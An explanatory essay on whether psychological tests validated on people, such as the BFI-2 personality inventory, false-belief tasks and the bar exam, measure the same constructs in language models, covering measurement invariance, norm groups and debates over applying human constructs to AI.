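# Do tests validated on humans measure the same thing in language models?

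## What a test score means and why a change of test-taker matters

A psychological test is a standard set of questions or tasks used to infer something about a person that can't be observed directly, such as how outgoing she is, how well she reasons, or whether she can keep track of what someone else believes. Psychologists built these tests to tell people apart. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast collections of text to produce a plausible continuation of any text they receive. A model can answer almost any written test, and researchers can score its answers just as they would a person's. It is harder to tell whether the model's score means the same thing as a person's, because psychologists established what the scores mean by studying people.

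A test's *construct* is the attribute its developers aim to measure, such as extraversion or reading ability. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) traces the word to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who used it to mean a "postulated attribute of people". Nobody can measure extraversion directly, so evidence that a questionnaire measures it has to come from the pattern of people's answers and from other facts about those people.

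### From construct to score

*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who...". Respondents rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The ratings yield a score for each of the "Big Five" personality domains: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality (called Neuroticism in older questionnaires) and Open-Mindedness.

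Soto and John started from the construct, the Big Five, which summarize differences between people in how they think, feel and behave. Within each domain, they chose three narrower traits that were prominent in earlier research on human personality. For Extraversion, these were sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

Soto and John then developed the items, the individual questions or statements, using data from 1,137 adults in Oregon, aged 18 to 89. Many of these adults had rated themselves over several years on hundreds of adjectives and phrases. Soto and John looked for wording that indicated one trait and not the others, so even at this stage the evidence for what a phrase indicated came from these adults' answers. For example, the phrase "Act as a leader" correlated .39 with Extraversion and no more than .25 with any other trait (0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one). They combined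 it with the adjective "dominant" to make the candidate item "Is dominant, acts as a leader".

The two psychologists gave their 110 candidate items to a calibration sample, the group whose answers decide which items stay. The sample consisted of 1,000 adults in English-speaking countries who had visited a website for free feedback on their personality. Half were men, and most were under 30.

People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and to deny being quiet. Researchers usually analyze such answers with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations across all the items. A construct treated as an unobserved cause of the answers is called a *latent trait*. An item's *factor loading* expresses how strongly the answers to it follow the trait. Soto and John, who used a close relative of the method,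 kept 60 items and then checked them on a fresh sample of 1,000 website visitors, because reusing the people who had helped to select the items would have inflated the result. In the fresh sample, "Is talkative" had a loading of .74 on Extraversion and .11 on Agreeableness. "Is less active than other people" had a loading of −.45 on Extraversion, which makes it a weaker indicator of the trait, in the opposite direction.

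A loading describes a group of respondents, because it is calculated from the differences between their answers. If all thousand people had given identical answers, there would have been no correlations to analyze. A loading cannot be calculated from a single person's questionnaire, or from a single model's. To run the analysis on language models, researchers must therefore decide what counts as one *respondent*, which could be a model, one run of a model, or a model playing one described character. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) left factor analysis out of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* because they saw no clear way to construct a sample of such respondents.

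Each BFI-2 domain has six *forward-keyed* items, where agreement means more of the trait, and six *reverse-keyed* items, where agreement means less. For Extraversion, "Is talkative" is forward-keyed and "Tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed ratings, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. A respondent who agrees equally with every statement therefore scores exactly 3 in every domain.

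Once the scorer has flipped those ratings, the items of a scale should rise and fall together. *Internal consistency* is the degree to which they do, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*, its simplest form is

alpha = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

The twelve Extraversion items had an alpha of .88, which corresponds to an average correlation of about .38. Four items with the same average correlation would reach only about .71, so a high alpha partly reflects the length of the test. It can also reflect repetition. Soto and John point out that a narrow scale, whose items all concern closely related behavior, will be more consistent and may predict less. A high alpha is a sign that the items correlate in the group that answered them, but it doesn't show why they correlate.

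An average rating of 3 or 4 means little without something to compare it with. *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms* describes an eight-year-old boy who made 15 correct substitutions in a minute on a letter-and-digit task. His score becomes informative once we know that 22% of his peers scored lower. Those peers are the *norm group*, the sample of people whose scores are used to interpret an individual's score. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items, suggests calling a score average if it lies within half a standard deviation of the group's mean, and otherwise low or high.

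The choice of comparison group can greatly change how a score is interpreted. Soto and John's website visitors averaged 3.92 on Open-Mindedness and their sample of university students averaged 3.66, with a standard deviation of about .65 in both groups. If the scores follow a normal curve, a person who averages 4.0 is at about the 55th percentile of the website visitors and about the 70th of the students. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* warns against using any ready-made norms, because users can seldom identify a population that their own sample represents.

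Because of the keying, a respondent who ignores the statements and picks the same option sixty times scores 3.0 in all five domains. Against the website sample, the half-deviation rule would class this respondent as average in Extraversion and Negative Emotionality and low in Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness. That looks like a personality, and nothing in the five scores would reveal that the answers were unrelated to the questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore regard a human-looking average as weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait.

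Sühr and colleagues follow the same chain from construct to score and find two places where it can fail for a language model. The loadings were estimated from people, so they may not hold for the model. The construct was also abstracted from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives, and even matching loadings would not establish that it fits a system without either. Sühr and colleagues further conclude that reading such scores as human traits is an error in principle. Whether or not they are right, researchers have to check whether the test carries over to models. Psychologists check for *measurement invariance*, the condition that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

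### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The standard professional guidance on testing in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). As Sireci and Benítez explain, the Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the SAT, a college admission exam designed for older adolescents, which nobody would use to assess young children. The aspect of validity that matters most for language models is *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

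*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) argues that a scale does not stay valid merely because a model can give plausible answers to it, since a change of respondent changes what the score could mean. The California State Personnel Board's *Selection Manual Appendix F* reproduces a rule from the Standards that anyone who uses a test in a way that has not been validated must justify that use, and collect new evidence if necessary.

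The Standards distinguish five sources of such evidence, and Sireci and Benítez illustrate each from ordinary testing practice.

Evidence based on *content* concerns how well the items match the construct. Expert teachers rated, on a six-point scale, how well each item in a reading test for adult learners in Massachusetts matched its curriculum objective. About 73% of the items had a median rating of four or more, and the rest became candidates for revision or removal.

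Evidence based on *response processes* concerns how test-takers get from a question to an answer. After Spanish and Dutch respondents rated the importance of family in their lives, interviewers asked them which people they had been thinking of. The Dutch word for family covers only the nuclear family, while the Spanish word also includes extended family, so the same rating could reflect different opinions.

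*Internal structure* concerns whether the answers group together as the theory predicts. Researchers check this with factor analysis and measures of internal consistency. Theorists had divided the skill of "computational thinking" into several dimensions, but the answers in one study suggested only one, which supported giving a single score instead of several.

*Relations to other variables* include *criterion evidence*, meaning evidence that scores predict something outside the test. Among 178 students who took both exams, scores on the Massachusetts reading test correlated more strongly with reading scores on a high-school equivalency exam (.73) than with its mathematics scores (.47), as one would hope. The BFI-2 also has criterion evidence. Soto and John had friends or partners of 184 students rate the students on the same questionnaire, and self-rated and peer-rated Extraversion correlated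 .69.

The *consequences* of testing are the effects of acting on the scores. Under United States employment guidelines, for instance, a test has a disparate impact if a protected group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest pass rate of any group.

Some of this evidence still applies when a language model takes the test. A teacher's judgment that an item concerns vocabulary, for example, remains largely true whoever answers it. Most of the other evidence came from people's answers, explanations and circumstances, so researchers would have to collect it again for a model. Interviews look especially hard to replace, because a model's account of how it reached an answer is also generated text, and researchers would need to check its accuracy.

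Specialists also disagree about how much validity should cover. Some hold that the only real question is whether a test measures what its makers intend, and that its use is a side issue. Lin describes a causal version of this view, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues put forward in 2004. They consider a measure valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Users of human tests can often assume the attribute exists, but for a model this has to be established first. Lin gives the example of a model that endorses "I worry about the future". Favorable statistics on the questionnaire would not settle whether the model has any anxiety to measure.

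### Capability tests and propensity tests

The human tests that researchers have given to language models differ in what they require of the respondent. A *capability test* concerns what the respondent can do, and its score is the number of correct answers. School exams are capability tests, and so is the false-belief task. In the best-known version of that task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The respondent must say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns.

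The correct answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that to reach it, a child must consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which Anne has made false. Psychologists call the ability to predict and explain behavior in this way *theory of mind*, and according to Leslie (1994), children show it in this task by about the age of four. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used a puppet-play method from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner to test the hypothesis that autistic children lack this ability. They compared these children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome.

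A wrong answer may not reflect trouble with beliefs, because the story is also demanding in other ways. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The plot is nearly the same, but the outdated record is a photograph instead of a belief. If a child fails the Sally-Anne task but passes the photograph task, there are much better grounds for suspecting a difficulty with beliefs in particular.

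A *propensity test* concerns what a respondent tends to do. It has no correct answers, so the scorer works from self-reports or choices. The BFI-2 is a propensity test, and "Is talkative" is a typical item. Inventories of honesty, deception and manipulative traits are also mostly propensity tests, and they depend on admissions. One such admission, "Manipulate others to get what I want", comes from a checklist of everyday behavior on which Soto and John's students reported how often they had done each thing in the past six months. A manipulative respondent has a reason to deny it, so some questionnaires include a scale for socially desirable answering. In the 120-item Big Five questionnaire described in NovoPsych's *International Personality Item Pool NEO 120 Item Version*, eight items serve this purpose, and a high score on them may indicate impression management or self-deception.

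The doubts about a model's score differ accordingly. A model that answers "the basket" has given the right answer, but it may have worked out what Sally believes or reproduced the ending of a much-discussed story. When a model agrees that it "is talkative", it is unclear whether that description fits anything the model does.

### How language models came to take these tests

Both kinds of test reached language models at about the same time. Jung and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Miotto and colleagues gave questionnaires on personality and values to GPT-3, an OpenAI model. In the same year another group assessed models for the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Sühr and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its next model, GPT-4, as the most prominent case. A table in the report compared the model's results on academic and professional exams,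 including the SAT, the GRE for graduate school and the LSAT for law school, with the distribution of human scores. The reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 had similar tables. Other researchers tried tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and by 2024 Strachan and colleagues had given theory-of-mind tests to both people and models.

Sühr and colleagues observe that people frequently take a model's high IQ score or stable Big Five profile to imply intelligence or personality in the human sense. Lin lists published reports that models show theory of mind, personality traits and moral reasoning, and treats each as a measurement claim that needs its own validation.

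If a model outscores 90% of the candidates on a law school admission test, we can report that result without a theory of measurement. An admissions officer who sees the same percentile on an application infers much more, for example that the candidate will cope with the course and can reason about cases that were not on the test. Those inferences rest on what is known about human candidates, so they may not hold for a model. Psychologists face a smaller version of this problem when they use a test developed for one human population on another, and they have developed statistical methods for dealing with it.

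## Measurement invariance and the dispute over comparing populations

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a common mood questionnaire, treats shame and guilt as negative feelings, which suits respondents in individualistic cultures. But people in collectivistic cultures see them somewhat positively, as signs of self-reflection and self-improvement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance*. So a high guilt rating may indicate low mood in one country and healthy self-examination in another, even if the translation is perfect.

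Psychologists who compare two populations need to rule out differences of this kind. William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993:

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait).

Here X stands for the answers and F for their distribution, and the equation has to hold at every level of the trait. The groups may still differ in their average level of the trait. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept, in which belonging to a group may affect a person's answers only by changing her trait level.

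To test for invariance, researchers need a model of how the trait produces an answer. The simplest has a single factor, and Sühr and colleagues use it to explain the problem with testing language models:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The intercept is the expected answer of a respondent whose trait level is zero, and researchers often set zero at the average of a reference group. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises for each unit of the trait. The error term covers everything else that affects the answer.

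### A score of 3.8 in two populations

In an invented example, a five-point Extraversion scale has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 for people, and an intercept of 3.8 and a loading of 0.2 for language models. Ignoring error, a person who scores 3.8 has a trait level of (3.8 − 3.0) / 0.8 = +1, one unit above the human average. A model with the same score has a trait level of (3.8 − 3.8) / 0.2 = 0.

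A researcher who applied the human figures to the models would also misjudge the differences between them. Models with trait levels of −1 and +1 would score 3.6 and 4.0, which the human formula converts to +0.75 and +1.25. Every model would look fairly extraverted, and a large difference between two models would shrink to a quarter of its size. The direction of the error also depends on the trait level. At +1, a model scores 4.0 and a person 3.8, but at +2 the model scores 4.2 and the person 4.6.

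In real research, nobody knows these numbers in advance. A high average on a single item could come from a high trait level or a high intercept, and the answers to that item alone can't distinguish the two. Comparing several items can help. If one group scores half a point higher on eleven Extraversion items and two points higher on the twelfth, and the loadings are similar, the twelfth item probably has a different intercept.

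### How researchers test for invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). They specify in advance which items belong to which trait, then check how well that factor model reproduces the data. They fit the model to both groups at once, in up to four steps, and at each step require more of its parameters to be equal across the groups. If a new requirement makes the fit much worse, that level of invariance fails.

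*Configural* invariance requires only that the same items load on the same traits in both populations. It supports the claim that answers group together in the same way, but not any numerical comparison.

*Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit change in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare correlations and regression coefficients, for example to see whether extraversion is more strongly related to income in one country than in another.

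*Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers normally require it before comparing the groups' average trait levels. If the models in the example had a loading of 0.8, like the people, but kept their intercept of 3.8, metric invariance would hold and scalar invariance would not. Comparisons among the models would be sound, but comparisons with people would overestimate each model's trait level by one unit.

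*Strict* invariance also requires equal error variances, meaning that the answers are equally noisy in both groups. If the errors are normally distributed, Meredith's definition requires exactly this. Most researchers still consider scalar invariance enough to compare trait averages.

Deciding whether the fit has become "much worse" takes some judgment. In large samples, even trivial differences are significant on the traditional chi-square test, so many researchers look at two fit indices, the CFI (close to 1 is good) and the RMSEA (close to 0 is good). *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) describes a rule that Chen proposed in 2007 for samples above 300: a requirement fails if it lowers the CFI by more than .01 and raises the RMSEA by more than .015.

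*Bringing back psychological empowerment in empowerment-oriented leadership* reports all four steps for a questionnaire about managers, which German and American samples answered.

| Level | Equal across the two countries | CFI | RMSEA | Increase in chi-square (degrees of freedom) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Pattern of loadings | .95 | .066 | – | Accepted |
| Metric | + loadings | .95 | .066 | 48.1 (23) | Accepted |
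| Scalar | + intercepts | .94 | .071 | 172.5 (17) | Borderline |
| Strict | + error variances | .92 | .083 | 389.2 (24) | Rejected |

The chi-square test alone would have rejected metric invariance too (p = .002). The CFI fell by exactly .010 at the scalar step, the maximum under Chen's rule. At the strict step, the CFI fell by .024, well over its limit, while the RMSEA rose by .012, just under its limit. Two competent analysts could draw different conclusions from these data, even though both groups were samples of people from industrialized countries.

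### Partial invariance and translated tests

Full scalar invariance is rare in comparisons across many countries, so researchers often fall back on *partial invariance*, which Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén introduced in 1989. The researcher identifies the items that work differently across groups, estimates separate loadings or intercepts for them in each group, and bases the comparison on the rest. According to Sokolov, Byrne and her colleagues held that two invariant items per construct were enough to compare trait averages, although some later studies suggest that two may not be enough.

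Researchers can't always tell from the data which items are fair. Suppose a scale has four items, and one group scores unexpectedly high on two of them relative to the other two. The first pair may exaggerate the trait in that group, or the second pair may understate it. Both explanations can fit the answers equally well but give different trait averages, so researchers have to choose between them on other grounds, such as the content of the items.

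Partial invariance is particularly useful for translated tests, where a single badly translated item can distort an average. On ability tests, the corresponding fault in one item is called differential item functioning. Even well-translated items need checking, as the Dutch and Spanish words for "family" showed. *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale* therefore does not assume that the four dimensions of a questionnaire on free will reappear in data from four languages. In the more flexible procedure described in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, researchers first looked for a suitable measurement model within each cultural group, then tested whether the models matched, and were prepared to shorten the scale if they did not. A shortened scale may cover less of what the original was meant to measure.

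A language model usually receives the same English wording as the people in the norm group, so any difference in what the items measure has to come from the respondent rather than from translation.

### Rising scores and the choice of norm group

Average scores on intelligence tests rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested whether these gains reflected higher intelligence, using five data sets in which different generations had taken the same tests. If the tests were invariant, higher underlying abilities would account for the gains on all the subtests. The tests were not invariant, because scores on some subtests had changed by more or less than the change in the underlying abilities could explain. Part of the gains therefore reflected something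 specific to particular subtests, and not all of the rise could be interpreted as a rise in intelligence.

*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) describes two experiments that deliberately produced a similar effect. Participants watched either a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, a kind of visual puzzle common in intelligence tests, or an irrelevant video. They then took a matrices test and an intelligence test. Those who had learned the rules did better on the matrices than their intelligence scores would predict, and the comparison between the groups severely violated invariance. A language model's training text may likewise contain many worked examples of a test's puzzles. If so, a high score would partly reflect familiarity with them.

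Norms also go out of date when scores rise, because the same number of correct answers earns a higher percentile against an older, lower-scoring group. A norm group can mislead because of the time of year its members took the test, as in the best-known case involving a language model. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored about 298 out of 400, or roughly the 90th percentile, on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this percentile matched approximate conversions from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and as a group they score well below candidates in general.

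Martínez then compared the same score with other groups. GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile overall, and to about the 48th on the essays, among candidates at a recent July sitting. He estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers, and at the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among those who passed, the group clients can hire.

GPT-4's answers were identical in every comparison, and only the norm group changed. Choosing the right group would still not have established invariance. It would have shown where GPT-4's score ranked among those of new lawyers, but not that the score reflected the same legal ability as theirs.

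### Is the requirement too strict?

In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues state the usual view that comparisons of average scores are meaningful only if the scale is invariant. Scales fail tests of invariance between countries so often that some researchers have come to doubt the requirement. Much of that argument has concerned an index of "emancipative values", which the political scientist Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The index combines twelve questions in four components: autonomy, equality, choice and voice. "Choice", for example, covers how far respondents consider homosexuality, abortion and divorce justifiable.

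In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods reported that the index was not comparable across cultures. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried something similar, but the groups differed so much that their models did not converge. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its links to other variables. Welzel also answered Rudnev in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), complaining that scholars were declaring constructs invalid despite their strong and meaningful relations with expected correlates.

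Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, added a mathematical argument that two countries can have different loadings merely because their averages differ, even if their citizens understand the questions identically. Because survey scales have end points, answers cannot vary much when a country's average is close to one of them, and items that hardly vary tend to produce weak correlations and loadings. On a scale from 1 to 10, the variance can reach 20.25 when the mean is 5.5, but no more than 4.25 when the mean is 1.5. They concluded that a failed invariance test does not prove a difference in understanding. They also found that such failures did not disturb the index's relations with other variables.

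A further argument is that a low correlation between items isn't a defect in every kind of measure. CFA assumes that a trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate, but some measures are simply totals. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a researcher can add up units of beer and wine whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, discusses survey respondents who think that rule by religious authorities is an essential part of democracy, and others who think the same of army takeovers. There is little reason to expect the two mistakes to occur together, but a sum of both could still indicate how badly people misunderstand democracy.

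The replies concentrated on the proposed alternative, checking an index against outside variables. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), by Bart Meuleman and colleagues, objects that this check already presupposes that the index is comparable, and gives two worked examples of how violations of invariance can substantially distort conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that researchers should not apply any single tool narrowly, but maintain that a biased measure can still correlate with what it should. In a small simulation, Sokolov had shown that country-level measurement bias contributed to the correlations between country averages. A strong correlation with an outside variable could thus come partly from the bias it is meant to exclude. Welzel and two of his co-authors stood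 by their position in *Against the Mainstream*, arguing that differences in group averages produce non-invariance arithmetically.

Welzel's side also points out that researchers compare countries by their averages, and that random errors cancel out across thousands of answers. But Sokolov shows that if everyone in a country shifts their answers for the same reason, averaging does not reduce the shift.

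Sokolov's own test of the index partly supported each side. He compared Welzel's ten "cultural zones" of the world, and the full index failed even configural invariance. In every zone at least one item had a loading below .30, and in some zones he had to drop items before the model would run. "Choice" was the only component with high loadings in every zone, but it also failed by the classical standard, since the CFI fell from 1.000 to .911 when he required equal loadings and to .557 when he required equal intercepts.

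Sokolov then tried a more lenient method, *approximate* invariance, which allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups. "Choice" passed across the ten zones with a tolerance of about ±0.2 for most differences, although one version of the analysis, which used the homosexuality item as its reference point, needed a wider tolerance. Results were more mixed between individual countries. The worst-fitting countries in the two problematic survey rounds were all Muslim-majority states, where acceptance of homosexuality was largely separate from acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov regards this as a real feature of those societies, not a fault in the survey.

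To see how much the correction mattered, he also compared countries' uncorrected averages on "choice" with averages from the approximate model. The correlation was between .905 and .935 in three of the four rounds he examined and .817 in the fourth. The uncorrected averages had given a broadly correct ranking of countries, with some noticeable errors.

Bratt found even closer agreement in the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Questions on trust did not meet the scalar standard across countries, but countries' plain averages still correlated at .98 or higher with scores that corrected for the differences. Agreement was weaker across survey rounds within single countries, with a correlation of only .786 for political trust in Belgium. Bratt recommends plain averages for describing countries, provided researchers have checked them against a more careful method.

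These results suggest that Welzel is right that failing a strict invariance test doesn't make every comparison worthless. But this holds for averages over large samples of people, on measures whose correlations with things outside the questionnaire researchers have studied for decades. A language model's questionnaire score has neither advantage, and neither side would accept it alone. Meuleman's side would ask for evidence of invariance before comparing the model with people, and Welzel's side would ask for strong links between the score and something outside the questionnaire.

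The dispute extends to research on language models. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models new scenarios based on Welzel's and Inglehart's value dimensions. They noted that the human index lacks scalar invariance, and tested whether the models' order stayed the same when the topic, role, language or sampling settings changed. The order was largely stable, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The results therefore support statements about which models lean further towards emancipative choices, but they do not place any model on a human scale, because no humans answered the scenarios.

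### What an invariance test can miss

A successful invariance test has a blind spot that follows from the one-factor model. Suppose that some influence raises every answer in one group, and that it raises each item in proportion to its loading. If *c* is the size of the influence, then

intercept + loading × trait + loading × *c* = intercept + loading × (trait + *c*).

The answers are the same as those of an unbiased group whose trait level is higher by *c*, so CFA will show equal loadings and intercepts, and the whole difference will appear as a difference in the trait.

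Bratt found a possible case of this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust dropped in those countries and recovered in the next round, while countries that kept their interviewers saw no such drop. This is probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. The two sets of countries were therefore not comparable in that round, but the invariance analysis did not detect the problem. It flagged a smaller share of loadings and intercepts as unequal in that round than in the rounds before and after. For social trust, the share was 6.9%, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. For political trust, it was 18.3%, compared with 27.1% and 23.0%.

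Questions without any definite meaning can also produce good statistics. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an experiment in which a researcher took a questionnaire on whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the key noun with the nonsense word "gavagai". The 400 participants rated statements such as "You can always substantially change how *gavagai* you are". Their answers had a clear factor structure and high internal consistency. Perhaps each participant settled on some meaning for the word and answered the near-identical statements accordingly.

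It is less certain whether an invariance test would expose such a questionnaire. John Protzko reported in 2022 that it would not. He randomly assigned about 1,500 people to answer questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", and the two sets of answers passed as measures of the same thing. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* reports an experiment with the same two topics in which invariance was severely violated. Because these results conflict, the nonsense questionnaires are weaker evidence against invariance tests than the survey on trust, in which the cause of the incomparability was known and the test still missed it.

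A similar uniform shift could occur in a language model. If training has taught a chatbot to describe itself as friendly and outgoing, it may agree that it is talkative and deny that it is quiet, shifting its answers to every Extraversion item toward higher extraversion. Reverse-keyed items, which detect respondents who agree with everything, would not detect this shift.

Comparing average trait levels in people and models therefore requires at least approximate invariance, because otherwise the gap between their scores may come from differences in intercepts and loadings, as in the example of the two scores of 3.8. Finding invariance would still not establish what the trait is. A model trained on human writing could learn which statements people tend to endorse together and how strongly, and so reproduce human loadings and intercepts. Its answers might then reflect extraversion, or a learned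 picture of how an extraverted person fills in a questionnaire. We could not distinguish these possibilities from the answers alone, so we would need evidence from the model's behavior elsewhere and an account of what extraversion could be in a language model.

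## Arguments over whether human constructs apply to language models

Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat a language model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number although the robot has no pulse. They call the mistake an "ontological error", an error about what exists, because it assumes that the model contains something for the test to measure.

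### Two kinds of mismatch

Part of their argument is that the BFI-2's loadings come from people. If the loadings differ in models, the five scores probably don't describe a model's personality and can't be used to predict its behavior.

Even without data, it's clear that researchers can't simply assume the loadings found in humans apply to models. But Sühr and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loadings are "a priori not the same". That doesn't follow, because without data the loadings for models are unknown and could turn out to be similar.

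The other part is about the construct, which would remain in doubt even if the loadings matched. If models behave differently from people, a different set of traits may describe them best. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust might mean nothing in a model, and that some dimensions that matter for models might have no human counterpart.

Some of these arguments depend on definitions. If personality means differences between *people*, no language model has one, however it answers, but that conclusion follows only from how we use the word. If we define personality more broadly, as stable differences in how respondents behave, we need evidence to decide whether models have one.

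Sühr and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can prove models lack personality, and that researchers can only investigate whether the Big Five explain models' answers as well as they explain people's. They would also accept human tests recalibrated for models. So their argument supports the conclusion that reading the scores as human traits is unjustified until there is evidence for it, which is a weaker claim than the phrase "ontological error" suggests. The heart rate monitor comparison is misleading here because we already know from the robot's design that it has no heart.

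The evidence could take a long time to collect. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists began to distinguish from short-term memory in 1974. Psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct.

### Why a human-like average is weak evidence

Sühr and colleagues object to inferring that a model has a human-like personality from the lack of a significant difference between its BFI-2 scores and the human averages. They argue that this result was likely whether or not the model has such a personality. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that an experiment supports a theory only if it put the theory in "grave danger" of refutation.

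The human averages they cite range from 2.89 for Negative Emotionality to 3.66 for Agreeableness. Random answers would average 3 in the long run, and repeating one option also gives a score of 3. On a twelve-item scale, random answers would score between about 2.6 and 3.4 roughly two-thirds of the time.

Machine learning researchers have made a similar mistake before. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that led an image classifier to its decision. The maps looked convincing, but later tests showed that many of the methods for making them produced similar maps for networks with random weights.

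A score far from the human average is also weak evidence about a test's validity, since plenty of people are unusually introverted or disagreeable. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a match between averages is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test. This conclusion follows from arithmetic and logic, so it doesn't depend on what models are like.

It applies only to averages, however, and some capability tests are much harder to pass by chance. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven models 40 new false-belief tasks. To get credit for a task, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly across eight versions of a story, some of which reversed the correct answer. Someone guessing between two answers each time would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Street,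 Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, report that GPT-4 also matched adults overall on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer can't explain such results.

### The case for judging models by their behavior

When a child solves false-belief tasks, psychologists take it as evidence of theory of mind. Kosinski asks whether we can draw the same conclusion about a model that solves them. He cites Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can only tell whether another person, an animal or a computer thinks or understands by observing its behavior.

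The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker sits in a room and follows instructions for responding to Chinese messages. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer, which also just follows instructions, cannot understand language.

Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in Searle's room, but he thinks the room resembles a single neuron more than a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room, whose operator follows instructions that reproduce the neuron's behavior exactly. In his view, the resulting replica would understand Chinese, although none of the operators would. He then imagines building the same replica from scratch by starting with one room, adding millions more, and training the network to predict the next word of Chinese texts until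 the replica is complete. He argues that because a single room has no theory of mind and the finished replica does, the ability must appear somewhere in between. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether today's models have reached that point.

If we accept that the replica understands Chinese, this argument needs no data to refute the claim that an artificial network could never have a psychological ability. But it can't show how far along the path any particular model is, or whether a false-belief task would detect the change.

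Even if behavior is our only direct evidence about other minds, we interpret a child's correct answer knowing that children have brains like ours and learn in broadly similar ways. We know much less of this kind about a model, so we need more evidence from its behavior. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) also ask for more evidence in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski. They point out that people with a theory of mind wrote the training texts and gave the feedback used in training, so a model might pass a test by recognizing patterns. They call for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new characters and objects, and for several kinds of evidence, as in research on animals. They don't rule out that models have a genuine theory of mind.

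Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* reports Kosinski's response: if a machine can pass these tasks without theory of mind, how do we know that people don't do the same? This is a fair challenge to anyone who trusts the tasks completely in children and not at all in models. But it challenges the tasks' validity in humans, and so gives us no additional reason to think that models have theory of mind.

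### Defining a construct by what it does
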